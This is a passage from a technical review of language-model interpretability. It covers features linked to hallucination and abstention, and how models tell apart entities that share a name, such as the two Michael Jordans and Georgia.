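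Other researchers have looked for signals tied more closely to the answer. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model, active just before the reply begins, that separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature also activates on phrases such as "under investigation" in ordinary text. *HalluSAE* (2026) links two late-layer features to errors in which a model replaces one entity with another. A forum post on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports that the model represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to decline. The model may therefore answer a question even when the vector contains a signal that it can't be answered.

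### Two people called Michael Jordan

The basketball player Michael Jordan shares his name, and therefore its tokens, with a prominent computer scientist, so a model needs context to identify which man a text is about. Nanda and colleagues guess that a model either ignores the less famous person or looks up a combined set of facts and later uses the context to separate them. They did not test this, and they note that it matters for only a small fraction of factual recall.

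A description can affect the vector at the end of a name only if it comes before that point. In "Michael Jordan, who teaches statistics", causal attention keeps the description out of the vector at " Jordan", so any correction has to happen at later tokens. In "the computer scientist Michael Jordan", the description comes first and is close enough for even the early layers to use. A third possibility, then, is that the early layers look up the right man directly.

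A combined vector would work for some questions but not others. Only one of the men is known for a sport, so a head that extracts sports would still find "basketball". But both men have a birthplace, and if the vector held the two places along similar directions, nothing would link each place to the right man. The model could avoid this by keeping each man's facts in separate directions, much as Qwen3 32B does for the current and previous characters in a story.

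*On Entity Identification in Language Models* tests this problem most closely, using names that refer to different things in different texts. It measures how well the last-token vectors of these names group by the entity meant, with a score that is 1 when the grouping is perfect at every level of ambiguity. In Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8 of 32. Mentions of the country Georgia and the US state were mixed together before the first layer but clearly separate by layer 8. All five models tested scored between 0.8 and 0.9 at their best layers.

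The vectors for different names of the same thing also need to be close together. On a test of this, Llama 2's score rose from 0.30 to 0.81 by layer 8 and was lower at layers 16 and 32, perhaps because the vectors had begun to represent the next word. Mentions that used very different names were still hard to group. The basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, scored only 0.5 on a measure of how well its mentions grouped together.

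The researchers gave the model every sentence twice and took the name's vector from the second copy, so that text after the name could affect it. This makes the task easier than ordinary reading, because the second "Georgia" can draw on the whole sentence and on the first "Georgia", which the model may already have interpreted. They also reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions with a method that uses the correct labels to find directions separating the entities. The result therefore shows that the vectors contain the distinction, but it may not be their most prominent feature.

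For Georgia, at least, the model can represent either meaning. But both meanings are well known, so this is weak evidence about how it represents a person with a much more famous namesake. Clear separation at layer 8 is also consistent with either two separate lookups or one combined lookup whose results the model has already separated.

Studies of models' answers show that shared names cause mistakes. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models documents about different people with the same name and asked questions such as where Michael Jordan was educated. The models often gave ambiguous answers or merged facts about different people. A combined vector might produce similar errors, but the models could also have mixed up the facts while reading the documents.

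*To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) tests knowledge from training instead, using names such as Apple that can mean a company or something else. The models could give information about both meanings when asked, but they chose the right one for only 85.3% of names on average. Adding a hint, as in "company Apple", raised this to 90.5%. With a hint, accuracy was 99% for the meaning a model preferred, which suggests that most of the remaining errors involved the other meaning. A model can therefore use its preferred meaning even when the word just before the name rules it out, though the answers alone don't show whether this happens in the name's vector or in later layers.
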